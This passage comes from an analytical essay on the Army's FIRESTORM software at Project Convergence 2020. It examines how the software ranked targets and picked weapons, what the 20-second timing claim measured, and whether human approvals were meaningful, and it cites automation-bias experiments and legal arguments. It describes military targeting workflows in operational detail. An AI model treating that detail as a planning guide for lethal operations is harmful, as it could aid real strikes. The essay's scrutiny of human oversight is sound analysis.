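In the ground phase, crewed and uncrewed vehicles patrolled the range while recognition software looked for armored vehicles. Aviation Week wrote that FIRESTORM "sent" the crewed vehicles to hit targets and "directed" soldiers to suppress the enemy with mortars until they could hit the target directly. Suppressing an enemy means firing to stop them from shooting or moving. If FIRESTORM chose that sequence, it was making a tactical plan as well as matching targets to weapons, which seems unlikely for software that had only one decision node in 2020. A few sentences later, Aviation Week wrote that FIRESTORM "sent recommendations", so the reporter probably used the earlier verbs loosely.

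With slew to cue, the software carried out more of an attack than it did with the howitzer. The howitzer's operator approved the order before it reached the gun. With a vehicle gun, the software could point the weapon before the gunner had seen the target, and Coffman did not say whether anyone had to approve the movement first. The gunner could still hold fire or turn the gun away with the joystick. But the gunner's main sights turn with the gun, so the software could also redirect the gunner's view. This could save a crew from a tank it had not noticed, but it could also distract the crew from a tank it was already watching.

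The gunner's check is probably the strongest of the three safeguards, because the gunner looks at the target afresh. It works less well when the target is distant or hidden by dust. Nobody appears to have published figures on how often gunners at Yuma held fire after a cue.

Patel told AFCEA a year later that FIRESTORM would stay out of direct fire, citing self-defense and the risk of hitting friendly troops. That appears to rule out this role, but she was talking about tank commanders shooting at targets they could already see, and slew to cue is most useful when the crew has not seen the target. For unseen targets she mentioned warning the crew, which is a smaller step than turning the gun automatically. Her team had probably narrowed the software's role, at least for tanks, though neither she nor Coffman announced a change.

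The generals' account is harder to reconcile with an Army press release that described the vehicle team as providing "artificial intelligence that can autonomously engage a target", since "engage" normally means attack. Breaking Defense's *Army Robots Hunt Tanks In Project Convergence* (2020) reported that a pair of scout robots at Yuma could find their own way, identify enemy forces and open fire, but that a human still decided whether to shoot. The release was probably careless publicity, though it may have described what the equipment could do if the Army allowed it. That would fit Coffman's remark that the technology to remove the human already existed.

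### Who performed each function

The table combines the three engagements, so not every entry applies to every shot.

| Function | Software | Person | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Prometheus found threats in satellite images | Operators at Lewis-McChord found the rocket launcher, in one account | C4ISRNET; Fox News |
| Identify | Recognition software labeled the object | Someone confirmed that it was a threat | AFCEA; Breaking Defense |
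| Set priority | FIRESTORM ranked the target | No role reported | Stars and Stripes; Murray and Hagner |
| Choose weapon | FIRESTORM picked one | An operator could refuse it | Fox News; C4ISRNET |
| Send order | FIRESTORM passed the data to the weapon | An operator approved it first | Breaking Defense; C4ISRNET |
| Aim | FIRESTORM turned vehicle guns toward targets | The gunner checked through the sights | Breaking Defense |
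| Fire | No role reported | The gunner or howitzer crew fired | Breaking Defense; Stars and Stripes |

People could stop an attack, but the software ranked the targets and picked the weapon, which determined the attack they were considering. None of the officials claimed that a person did either during these engagements, so the Army's defense is mainly about permission to shoot. People may have set the priorities beforehand, as they did for SHOT, but nobody has said so publicly about FIRESTORM.

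### When the person first had a say

Coffman's rule that a person must confirm the threat before any fire mission doesn't require the confirmation to come before the software pairs the target with a weapon. A commander can meet the rule by looking at the recommendation and approving the target and the weapon together. The rule is therefore compatible with the account in Stars and Stripes, which wrote that a human "finally became involved" only after FIRESTORM had identified the target, ranked it and recommended a howitzer.

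AFCEA's version is harder to reconcile with the other two. In it, a person approves the target, the software chooses a weapon, and a person confirms the release. C4ISRNET, which attended the same day's events, lists only one approval, after the recommendation. The procedure may have varied, since the sensors differed between engagements and engineers changed the code every night. For the satellite shots, a single approval at Yuma seems most likely, with an extra check when operators sent a drone to look at the target.

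With two approvals, someone first has to identify the object, whereas with one, the same person receives a proposal in which the object already has a label, a rank and an assigned weapon. People may then question the label less because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking.

Accounts also differ on who gave the approval. Stars and Stripes said a commander made the decision to strike, while C4ISRNET and George refer to operators. Breaking Defense had reported in August 2020 that the Army was still working out who would give it. A commander can judge whether a target is worth attacking, whereas an operator at a laptop may have had the authority to accept a sensible-looking recommendation but not to change the plan behind it.

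### "Recommends" and "missions"

Coffman said that FIRESTORM "recommends the best shooter" and also "missions" the effectors, meaning that it gives weapons a task, according to Fox News' *New Army accelerated multi-node attack enabled by AI at Project Convergence 2020*. Lacdan similarly wrote for the Army's own news service that the software "tasks the shooters". A task is normally an order, so "missions" and "tasks" imply more power than "recommends", which leaves the decision to someone else.

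The simplest explanation is that FIRESTORM recommended a weapon and then, once a person approved, gave it the task. This fits C4ISRNET's account, in which the data went to the weapon only after an operator had accepted the recommendation. Vehicle guns may have been an exception. If a gun could turn without anyone's approval, the software had already given it a task, although the gunner still decided whether to shoot.

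### How much pairing authority FIRESTORM held

Pairing authority is the power to decide, rather than suggest, which weapon engages which target. FIRESTORM formally had none, because a person could refuse any pairing before anyone fired. In practice, it determined which option that person considered, because it recommended a single weapon and refusing that weapon was not the same as choosing a better one.

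No official explained what happened after an operator refused the software's recommendation. The software might have offered its second choice, or the operator might have picked a weapon from the map. If the operator instead had to go back to the telephone and the older procedure, refusing would have added minutes, and an operator in a hurry would have had a good reason to accept a weapon that was merely adequate.

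Approving recommendations one at a time also makes it hard to spot a poor overall plan. In the earlier invented example, firing the missile at the air-defense launcher and the howitzer at the tank destroys less value than swapping their targets. An operator who saw the two recommendations separately would probably approve both, because the missile is the better weapon against the launcher and the howitzer is the only weapon left for the tank.

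The approvals also protected against wrong attacks much better than against missed ones. If FIRESTORM ranked a target low, nobody had to confirm the decision not to attack it. An operator could still notice the target on the map and raise it unprompted.

Defenders of the software can fairly reply that commanders have always relied on staff officers who bring them one recommended plan. Those officers influence decisions in a similar way, and nobody thinks this puts them in command. But a commander can ask a staff officer what the alternatives were and why they were worse. Nothing published about the 2020 version shows that operators could get this information from FIRESTORM.

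At Yuma, the software had little power over the choice of weapon because there were so few options. That power would grow with the size of the force. If 20 weapons could reach a target, a single recommendation would leave out 19, and an operator would have little hope of comparing them unaided. The Army's account is convincing that people had the authority to shoot, but its own officials mostly credited the software with choosing the weapon.

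Records from the exercise could show how much the operators' approval affected the pairings. The Army probably has some, since Murray told Defense News that most of the roughly 500 people at Yuma were data collectors. In an earlier test in Germany, Nelson's team put data managers along the chain to record how quickly information moved between points, according to C4ISRNET's *How the Army plans to use space and artificial intelligence*. Such timings don't show how people decided. To show that, the log for each recommendation would need to include any alternatives on the screen, whether the operator opened an image of the target, whether the operator accepted or rejected the weapon, and what happened next.

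A count of rejections would not show whether operators were checking the software's recommendations. If they accepted all 350, the software may have been very good, or the operators may have approved them without checking. They also knew that the targets were mock-ups on a test range, which gave them little reason to refuse. The Army could learn more by inserting recommendations that it knew to be wrong, such as a strike on a civilian truck labeled as a launcher, and counting how many the operators rejected.

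The Army could also ask experienced fire support officers to pair the same targets without seeing FIRESTORM's choices. If they usually picked the same weapons, the software's influence made little difference to the result. If they often picked different weapons but accepted FIRESTORM's choices when they saw them, the software was in effect determining the pairings. For vehicle guns, the Army could record how often gunners turned the gun away or held fire after the software aimed it.

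## What the 20-second claim measured

How long operators had to give their approvals depends on what the Army meant by 20 seconds. In September 2020, before the demonstrations at Yuma, General Murray said on a webcast that the Army had "some success" in going from satellite detection to shots fired in less than 20 seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Target Gone In 20 Seconds*. Lacdan, apparently covering the same talk for the Army's news service, wrote that the demonstration should take less than 20 seconds to be successful, which makes the figure a goal. Murray's quoted words favor reading it as a result, though "some success" suggests that other attempts took longer.

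Coffman was more careful that month. He told Breaking Defense that his team was still collecting data "to get an exact number" and claimed only a fall from tens of minutes to seconds. The Army does not appear to have published that number.

### The published timings

Two other sources widen the range of reported times. Government Executive's *Inside the Army's Fearless, Messy, Networked Warfare Experiment* (2020), written by a reporter at Yuma, reported a cut from 15 minutes to less than one. After the 2021 exercise, Lieutenant General James Richardson, Murray's acting successor, gave a different starting figure at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, which published the discussion as *Project Convergence: An Experiment for Multidomain Operations*.

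| Source | Older process | New process | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murray, in Breaking Defense | Tens of minutes | Under 20 seconds | Satellite detection to artillery firing |
| C4ISRNET | 20 minutes | 20 seconds | Collection of sensor data to the order to engage |
| Stars and Stripes | Tens of minutes | Under 1 minute | Satellite detection to howitzer firing, including the commander's decision |
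| Government Executive | 15 minutes | Under 1 minute | Sensing a target to hitting it |
| Aviation Week | About 20 minutes | About 20 seconds | The "decision cycle" |
| Fox News | Up to 20 minutes | As little as 20 seconds in some cases | The entire sensor-to-shooter process |
| Murray and Hagner | 10 to 20 minutes | Under 30 seconds | A call for fire, from sensor to shooter |
| AFCEA | Almost 20 minutes | 32 seconds | Relaying data to soldiers, and later in the same article making a decision |
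| Richardson, at CSIS | About 14 minutes on average | "Seconds", after the 2021 exercise | Seeing a target to putting rounds on it |

Depending on the row, the process became at least 15 times faster or 60 times faster. These figures come from timings that end at different events, so they can't be averaged or treated as repeated measurements of the same quantity.

The 20 seconds cannot include the shell's full flight in the satellite shot of 23 September. To travel 40 kilometers in that time, a shell would have to average 2 kilometers per second, about twice the speed at which a howitzer can fire it. C4ISRNET reported that the steps from identifying that target to sending the order took less time than the shell's flight. Government Executive's figure of "less than one" minute to a hit doesn't fit that shot either, because the flight alone probably took longer. It could fit a vehicle gun or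 a missile from a nearby drone.

Some of the older figures, including Murray's "tens of minutes" and Richardson's 14 minutes, measure the time until a round hit the target. Comparing them with the time to an order exaggerates the gain, but only slightly, because a round's flight of a minute or two is a small part of 14 minutes.

If the 20 seconds ended with a gunshot, as Murray said, they included the howitzer crew's work, and the crew would have needed to be waiting with a loaded gun. C4ISRNET's definition, which ends with the order, is easier to believe. It also fits the Stars and Stripes account, since an order after 20 seconds would leave the crew up to 40 seconds to aim and fire within the minute.

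All the figures are timed from when a sensor has collected data or detected a target, so they leave out the wait for the sensor to arrive. Gary Lambert, who led the data analysis for the 2021 exercise, told the CSIS audience that the teams had concentrated on the stretch from satellite to weapon and were "kind of forgetting" how hard it is to get a satellite into position, or how long they might wait for it to come around again. A satellite in low orbit takes about an hour and a half to circle the Earth. Nelson told Breaking Defense that in 2020 people also still had to assign military satellites their tasks. The comparison with the older process is still fair on this point, because its 10 to 20 minutes also leave out the time an observer spends reaching a hilltop.

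None of the sources gives the number of trials, an average for Yuma or the slowest run. C4ISRNET wrote that the time depended on network quality and the number of hops the data made. Murray also gave a range of 10 to 20 seconds, and Fox News's phrase "in some cases" suggests that 20 seconds was a good run. The 32-second figure is precise enough that it may have come from a log, but AFCEA did not explain its source. The two figures would be compatible if 20 seconds was a best time and 32 an average, but no official has said this.

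Richardson's 14 minutes is the best of the older figures because he called it an average and described its source. It covers the time from when a soldier at the Army's National Training Center in California sees the opposing force coming down a valley until rounds reach the target. That figure comes from a mock battle against an opponent who maneuvers, while the Yuma times came from a planned demonstration against targets that the organizers had put out. Part of the difference between 14 minutes and 20 seconds may therefore come from the change of setting.

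### Machine time and human time

The 20 seconds had to include the work of people as well as computers. For the satellite shot, an operator forwarded the target message and someone at Yuma approved the recommendation.

Signal travel accounted for very little of the machine time. Major General Peter Gallagher, who directed the Army's network modernization, told Breaking Defense (*‘Improvised Mode’*, 2020) that the main link for satellite data ran through geosynchronous satellites, which orbit about 36,000 kilometers up. A radio signal takes only about a quarter of a second to travel up and back. Processing the images and resending messages over a poor link probably took much longer, though no source gives the times.

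Visitors on 23 September sat in a small warehouse behind 10 Army operators, with four large screens showing the range and four showing the software. FIRESTORM's recommendations popped up "often in the blink of an eye", according to C4ISRNET's *At Project Convergence, the US Army experienced success and failure* (2020). That describes how fast the software produced an answer. No published account of the exercise appears to say how long an operator then looked at it. The closest is the minute reported by Stars and Stripes, which includes the commander's decision but isn't broken down into steps.

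The sources also disagree about what saved the time. Murray and Hagner credit the artificial intelligence in FIRESTORM with the cut from minutes to seconds, while Aviation Week credits the satellites, the network and artificial intelligence together. Murray also told C4ISRNET that his teams had expected to retype information from one system into another and were surprised that they could link the machines directly. Such retyping is common. *Defense Command and Control*, an April 2025 audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, describes analysts in military operations centers who manually transfer data between systems.

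Direct links probably saved more time than automating the choice of weapon, since AFATDS had already automated that choice and missions were still slow. To find out how much FIRESTORM contributed, the Army would have to run the same targets over the same network with a person choosing the weapon. If that took 40 seconds, FIRESTORM would have saved 20 seconds, and the links would account for the rest of the reduction from the original 10 to 20 minutes.

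### An upper limit on approval time

The published totals still put a ceiling on the time for approval. Let T be the total time, m the time that machines needed and n the number of approvals. If the approvals came one after the other, their average length was at most

(T − m) / n

If processing and transmission took 8 seconds of a 20-second chain, to use an illustrative figure, 12 seconds would remain for people. The two approvals that AFCEA described would then average 6 seconds each, while the operator giving the single approval that C4ISRNET described would have all 12.

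The 8 seconds is an invented number, and the answer is sensitive to it.

| Total time | Assumed machine time | One approval | Two approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 2 seconds | 18 seconds | 9 seconds each |
| 20 seconds | 8 seconds | 12 seconds | 6 seconds each |
| 20 seconds | 15 seconds | 5 seconds | 2.5 seconds each |
| 32 seconds | 8 seconds | 24 seconds | 12 seconds each |

Regardless of the assumption, two approvals in a 20-second chain could not have averaged more than 10 seconds each, even if the machines had needed no time. The actual approval times were probably shorter than those in the table, because the same seconds also had to cover forwarding the message, opening an image and clicking through the menus.

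However, the limit applies only to approvals made during the timed interval. A drone flying at 100 kilometers per hour covers about 550 meters in 20 seconds, so unless the drone sent to check a target was already overhead, the check must have happened before the timing began or in a slower run. Murray and Hagner describe their interval in one place as running from target identification to engagement. If a person identified the target, they could have taken several minutes to do so without affecting the published figure.

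It also applies only to runs that took 20 seconds. If most took a minute, operators usually had longer. The Army's 20-second figure and its assurance about human control may therefore apply to different runs, and only a log of individual runs could show how often both were true of the same one.

### The case that the demonstration proved little

Even if the Army once ordered fire 20 seconds after a detection, it might not be able to do so in a war. The organizers chose what visitors saw. Murray told Government Executive that his teams had started six weeks earlier with "a lot more technology than we demonstrated today" and had sorted what would be ready from what would not. They also knew the range. On a closed test range, staff can clear the airspace and account for friendly troops beforehand. Both checks can delay an ordinary mission by minutes, and no account of the demonstration mentions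 anyone performing them during the 20 seconds.

A specialist signal battalion supplied satellite equipment that the vast majority of Army units lacked. Many of the systems had never connected to anything outside a laboratory until June, Gallagher told Breaking Defense, and he called the arrangement "definitely improvised mode". Plugging into the wrong port could cause trouble across the network, and scientists who changed a setting to fix a local fault sometimes created a wider one.

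Because engineers rewrote the code every night, a time recorded in August and one recorded in late September may describe different versions of the system. The engineers were also adjusting the code to one desert and one set of mock-ups. Murray saw the nightly work as a preview of how the Army would fight, with young soldiers recoding software in command posts. That might work, but the Army's first group of about 25 was not due to start training until January 2021.

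Several shots failed in front of the visitors on 23 September, though accounts differ on how many. C4ISRNET counted two misses. In the first, one Gray Eagle drone found a target and was supposed to guide a glide bomb released by a second drone, but the network connection dropped and the bomb missed, as Murray later confirmed. In the second, a shell from the prototype howitzer landed beside its target without exploding. Roque (2020) wrote of "multiple misfires", and Government Executive reported that the video showed a target still standing several times. The higher count may be right, because Brigadier General John Rafferty, who ran the Army's long-range artillery programs, said the shell "didn't go off every time", which suggests more than one dud.

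The lost link weakens the 20-second claim more than the shell that failed to explode, because the timing depended on the same experimental network but not on whether the shell exploded. If the network had dropped between FIRESTORM and the howitzer, the order would have waited until someone restored the connection. Roque wrote that the failures raised questions on site about whether the network was a single point of failure.

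Aided target recognition was another weak point. Coffman called it "brittle" and wanted more training data and more work on recognizing targets from vehicles moving over rough ground. The Army had already used more than 3.5 million images of tanks and other vehicles to train the software for the exercise, according to C4ISRNET. A vehicle the software overlooks has no sensor-to-shooter time, so the published figures leave out missed targets, and a unit could have an excellent average even if it missed half the enemy.

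The event was also small. Coffman said the network would not scale, and General James McConville, the Army's chief of staff, told AFCEA that it was basically a network for a tactical brigade and was "never designed to operate at these ranges". Connections between ground and air were a particular problem, and crosswinds grounded aircraft on many days.

Delays on a shared network tend to grow with traffic, so a time measured on a quiet network is a poor guide to the time on a busy one. The 2021 exercise grew from about 30 technologies to more than 110. Colonel Toby Magsig, who planned that exercise, told the CSIS audience that on some days units' reports of their own positions alone took up 96 percent of the available capacity. An enemy would make this worse by jamming the links, which Murray had warned of in September 2020.

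### The Army's reply

The Army answered that it had gone to Yuma to find these faults. Army Secretary Ryan McCarthy called the event "an experiment to know what we needed to fix", according to The National Interest's *The U.S. Army’s Project Convergence 2020 Is the Future of War*. Murray said that it was "OK to fail" and that soldiers, who are unused to failing, would have to learn this. Coffman told C4ISRNET that the team had come to move information from the sensor to the weapon faster, not for "a precision fires exercise", so a dud shell at the end did not matter for that purpose.

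This is a good answer to the misfires. The Army also deserves some credit for letting reporters watch them. Government Executive noted that the Air Force kept its comparable trials mostly out of public view and told reporters about the successes afterward.

The 20-second result came from an event built to find faults, with staff on hand to repair them. Such an event can show that the result is possible, but not how often a unit would achieve it. McCarthy came close to admitting this when he said that artificial intelligence needs hundreds or thousands of repetitions. "And you might have seen the fourth rep," he told reporters. "Come back when there's 400." Yet before the event he had called Project Convergence a much more effective means of operational testing, and an operational test is supposed to show how equipment performs in the hands of ordinary troops.

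Murray also claimed more than the day's results supported. He told Government Executive that missing a couple of targets "really doesn't matter" because the key elements, the ability to see, decide and act first, had "worked perfectly". But one of the misses came from a lost data link, and the purpose of the exercise was to move data. He was more convincing when he told C4ISRNET that the network worked but "took a tremendous amount of work to get it to work".

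Supporters of the Army also worried about later events. The Heritage Foundation's *Its Success Could Draw Army Astray* accepted that the first exercise had been a great success but warned that the series could lose its value as a set of experiments if it grew too quickly. Murray and Hagner called such concerns valid.

The exercise proved more than the skeptics allow, though they are right that the 20-second figure did not measure how FIRESTORM would perform in a war. It showed that computers could remove most of the delay when the links worked, the recognition software found the target and the other checks were already complete. Even the slowest figure, just under a minute from satellite to gunshot, is far below 10 minutes, and the misfires don't account for that gap.

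### Who has checked the figure

No independent evaluation of the 2020 timings appears to be public. The Army collected a lot of data at Yuma, and Aviation Week reported that the Army expected to produce results and recommendations by early 2021. Murray and Hagner's article came out that October and gave the timing in one sentence, without a method or a sample size.

The Army analyzed the 2021 exercise more formally. More than 300 analysts and data collectors took part, using system logs and observations of soldiers with the equipment. They came from four agencies, three of them part of Army Futures Command, which ran the exercise. Lambert argued at CSIS that his agency's direct line to Richardson kept it free of pressure from the sponsors of particular weapons. That may be so, but Richardson led the whole effort and had an interest in its success. The fourth agency, the Army Test and Evaluation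 Command, was outside his command, though he described its team as "completely embedded" in it. Magsig said the Army had passed its findings to commanders at the secret and top secret levels, so there may be detailed timings that outsiders can't see.

GAO's 2025 audit examined the wider Defense Department plan that includes Project Convergence. It found that the department had no framework for tracking progress toward its goals and did not widely share lessons from its experiments. These are criticisms of management, and the auditors do not appear to have checked the sensor-to-shooter times.

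The Pentagon's operational test office does not seem to have published an evaluation of FIRESTORM either. This is unsurprising because the office mainly oversees formal acquisition programs. FIRESTORM was not a program of record, so it could become famous without reaching the stage when outside testers would normally time it.

The Army has since assessed other systems in more detail. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) describes evaluation reports by the Army Test and Evaluation Command on trials of a newer command network. In its report on a trial in early 2026, the command judged the network's communications resilient and effective but noted that the trial had not stressed them to full capacity. Nobody has published a comparable statement of the conditions behind FIRESTORM's 20-second figure.

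## The view that an approval of a few seconds carries little judgement

Critics of automated targeting doubt that the person who approves each attack has enough time and information to do anything except agree. Few of them have written about FIRESTORM, so they rely mostly on research into other targeting systems and air defense. Their argument applies to FIRESTORM only as far as its operators worked under similar conditions.

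### How an approval becomes a formality

The argument has five steps:

1. The software frames the choice, because it ranks the targets and picks a weapon before the operator sees anything.
2. The operator sees one favored option.
3. Time is short. Two approvals in a 20-second chain could average at most 10 seconds each.
4. Rejecting takes more effort than accepting. An operator who refused a recommendation probably had to find another weapon or let the target go, and perhaps explain the delay to a commander.
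5. Approval becomes routine. After enough good recommendations, the operator stops looking closely, although the rules still require the click.

Framing is the hardest of these problems for an operator to overcome, because the software narrows the options before the commander knows there was a choice. An article in War on the Rocks (2026), an online magazine about strategy, calls this the "triage trap" and distinguishes it from automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets but gives too much weight to the one the software favors. An alert commander can resist automation bias but can't reconsider an option that was never shown. The article blames armies that reward speed and apparent certainty, not the software.

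Major Jason DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, makes the legal version of the argument in *The End of the Loop* (2026). He objects that the phrase "human in the loop" sets no minimum standard for what the human does. It covers both a person who understands the information and can change the result and one who presses "fire" whenever a red light comes on. He cites the robotics scholar Peter Asaro, who argues that a lethal decision is legitimate only if a trained, well-informed and accountable person has enough time to deliberate.

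DiNapoli's example of a rubber stamp is C-RAM rather than FIRESTORM. C-RAM is a gun system that detects and shoots down incoming rockets and shells, so an operator who hesitates may let a shell land on the base. A FIRESTORM operator looking at a parked launcher could often take another minute, unless the launcher was about to fire or move. Much of the time pressure on FIRESTORM's operators therefore came from the Army's own goal of firing sooner, and a commander could have relaxed that goal.

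DiNapoli uses FIRESTORM to show a gap in the rules. Defense Department Directive 3000.09, the main US policy on autonomous weapons, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it applies only to weapon systems. Michael Meier, a senior Army adviser on the law of war, pointed out that FIRESTORM was not a weapon system, and neither were Prometheus and the TITAN ground station that supplied it with targets. The directive therefore governed none of them. The law of war still bound whoever ordered the shot, but no public US policy specified how much judgment that person had to apply to the software's recommendation. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, describes a similar gap in Australian doctrine, which doesn't set a clear standard for a soldier who acts on an AI recommendation.

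Someone can be blamed for a decision they had little chance to make. DiNapoli describes the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS John S. McCain and a tanker near Singapore, which killed ten sailors. The Navy blamed the crew, but the National Transportation Safety Board later found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. An operator who approved a bad FIRESTORM recommendation could be blamed in the same way, because investigators would find the operator's click much more easily than the reason for FIRESTORM's ranking.

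### What an operator would have to check

A person has to answer at least four questions to exercise judgement over a recommendation. The table lists each question alongside what the Tactical Assault Kit, the map software used at Yuma, could show, according to published accounts.

| Question | What the operator needs | What the screen offered |
|---|---|---|
| Is the target what the label says? | A clear image, or a report from a second sensor | Images and live video, if the operator opened them |
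| Are civilians or friendly troops near? | A recent view of the surrounding area | Friendly positions, but no reported information on civilians |
| Is the weapon proportionate? | An estimate of the damage around the target and of the target's importance | A ranking of the target, but no reported damage estimate |
| Is there a better option? | The other weapons in range and the reasons against them | One recommended weapon |

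The law of war's proportionality rule forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. A howitzer strike that is proportionate in an empty desert can be disproportionate beside a school, so nobody can judge proportionality from the type of target and weapon alone.

Holding fire may be the better option even when an attack is lawful. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, points out that the law permits attacks on enemy forces but doesn't require them, and that armies often hold back for moral or practical reasons. He compares a hypothetical human team that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with software that finds 50 in a day. If people approve each target on its merits, they may cause far more destruction than before without breaking any rule. An operator who judges recommendations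 one at a time would find this hard to notice.

Operators at Yuma could act on a recommendation with "just a few clicks of the mouse", as C4ISRNET put it. Critics can make too much of that phrase, because it describes only the effort of sending an order. An officer who had watched a launcher on video for five minutes would also need only a few clicks. But operators apparently did not have to open the video, so the quickest way to send an order skipped the most useful check.

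In ten seconds, an operator may be able to look at an image that is already open and check the map for friendly units nearby, but can't estimate the damage to surrounding buildings or compare several weapons unless someone has done that work beforehand. The exercise at Yuma could not test how operators would cope with civilians near a target, because there were none on the closed range.

### The lawyer at the map board

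In earlier wars, some of those questions went to a lawyer. Breaking Defense's *Artificial Intelligence, Lawyers And Laws Of War* reports that General Murray described the practice at an April 2021 conference on the law of future war. When he commanded troops in Afghanistan, he made life-and-death decisions around a map or digital display with his intelligence, operations and fire support officers and the command's lawyer, who always had a say on whether an action was legal.

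Murray did not expect this to continue. In a future war, he said, "you're not going to have 30 seconds to stand around a mapboard", and chances for a detailed discussion would be "few and far between". He offered no solution, and the speakers who followed him didn't appear to have one either.

Murray's remark casts doubt on the more hopeful account of automation, in which software takes over routine work and people have more time for serious questions. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* says people could concentrate on matters such as compliance with the law of war, but only "in a perfect world". Murray expected less time for legal discussion, even though his command was developing software that was supposed to save time.

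The loss would be smaller for routine artillery missions than his memories of Afghanistan suggest. The usual steps of a call for fire don't include a lawyer, so FIRESTORM could not have removed one. The loss would matter more for strikes that a brigade or division headquarters used to discuss, especially near towns.

Breaking Defense added that the Army needed soldiers to trust artificial intelligence enough to use it, but not so much that they would mindlessly click "okay". The danger is evident in air defense, where Patriot missile batteries in automated mode mistakenly killed three US and British airmen in 2003.

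### Experiments on following a machine's advice

Researchers have tested automation bias more than any other part of the critics' argument, and the recent military results are better than the critics would predict. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. The cadets had to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. They had 7 or 10 seconds for each of ten images. After answering, they received advice, some of it deliberately wrong, from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could change their answer.

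The researchers compared the cadets with 702 civilians aged 25 or under who had attended university. The civilians came from an earlier survey experiment by Horowitz and Kahn, which used the same task with 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that when the AI gave wrong advice on the easier images, cadets switched to the wrong answer 8.3 percent of the time and civilians 18.2 percent. The paper's lower figures of 3.9 and 9.0 percent are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was correct.

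The gap is probably real, but it is hard to say how much of it reflects better judgment about AI. In untimed practice, the cadets identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly. The civilians identified only 52 percent, which is close to chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. A difference between the groups remains after adjusting for practice scores, though the cadets made only 20 errors of this kind in total.

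Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44 percent of rounds, about the same as civilians, and treat this as algorithm aversion, an unjustified reluctance to rely on software. That figure is doubtful because the number of rounds it is based on matches the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. It therefore seems to include many rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer and there was nothing to change. For the same reason, 8.3 percent probably understates how often cadets followed wrong advice that contradicted their first answer.

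The most important difference for artillery staff is that the cadets committed to an answer before they saw any advice, whereas FIRESTORM's operators saw a target that already had a label and a recommended weapon. The operators therefore had no first answer of their own to defend. The experiment shows how well future officers resist advice that contradicts them, but not how well they notice an error in a ready-made proposal. It also tested only identification, which took up the whole 7 or 10 seconds. Trained staff would know their equipment better than the cadets knew these aircraft, but they would have more to check.

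Ten images were also too few to show whether approval becomes routine. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested. An operator who had heard Brigadier General Coffman call FIRESTORM "absolutely an amazing technology", and had then seen it work for weeks, would have had both reasons to stop checking.

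A larger study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), found the opposite of automation bias. Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of an AI system used in military targeting and ran two experiments on a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky writes that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if many civilians were likely to be harmed. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), explanations also led to more thoughtful evaluations.

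This is better evidence than the West Point study of how military personnel approve strikes, because the participants decided whether to approve a strike rather than choosing between two aircraft. It suggests that a bare recommendation like FIRESTORM's could make operators more suspicious. But a person can trust software less than they trust an intelligence officer and still approve a bad strike, and the comparison doesn't measure how many errors participants caught. An artillery officer firing at a vehicle in open country might also be less cautious than someone considering a strike among civilians. Shereshevsky himself warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

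Research outside the military also suggests that experts are less vulnerable to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the studies that found it used paid online workers, who had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker when experts did work that resembled their own jobs, and all four studies that found none tested experts in this way. Artillery staff choosing a howitzer would fit that description well, though the survey also notes that harder tasks increase the bias.

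The US Air Force's DASH 2 trial in 2025 came closest to testing the task FIRESTORM performs. The Air Force asked seven teams to write software that matches weapons to targets, then compared crews working with and without it. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, the software made recommendations in less than ten seconds and was about as accurate as people. Two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

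That result complicates the complaint that FIRESTORM showed only one option. Someone reading 6,000 solutions in the same hour would have 0.6 seconds for each, so software would still have to narrow the list. Three or four options, with reasons, would help an operator far more than one option or 300.

In at least one DASH 2 case, only 70 percent of the recommendations were valid before an adjustment that would have raised the figure above 90, so crews had errors to catch. The Air Force collected data on the crews' performance and workload, but the announcement doesn't give the number of invalid recommendations they accepted, which is the result most relevant to FIRESTORM.

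Together, the experiments weaken the claim that trained officers will approve whatever a machine suggests. They are much weaker evidence against the complaint that officers have too little time and information. Even a skeptical officer can't weigh a risk to civilians that the screen doesn't show, or compare weapons that the software has left out.

### Judgment exercised in advance

DiNapoli also has a good reply to the critics. He considers human control meaningful if people can understand and shape a system's outcomes, and he argues that they can do this at three stages: when they design and test the system, when they take part in its decisions, and when they supervise its results and correct it. If they have less control at one stage, they need more at another.

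On this view, the speed of software does not by itself make human control an illusion. DiNapoli writes that an orchestra's conductor doesn't have to play every instrument. Coffman boasted that FIRESTORM paired targets and weapons "faster than any human could execute", but that speed would not in itself be an objection as long as people had decided beforehand what counted as a good pairing.

Artillery units already work this way when their AFATDS software applies guidance that a commander approved before the battle. A lawyer can review that guidance hours before it is needed. The staff could, for example, forbid howitzer fire within a set distance of a town, or require live video before any attack on a vehicle that civilians also use. An operator with ten seconds to decide then only needs to check that the case fits the rules. This would restore some of the legal discussion that Murray expected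 to lose, and it would happen under less pressure.

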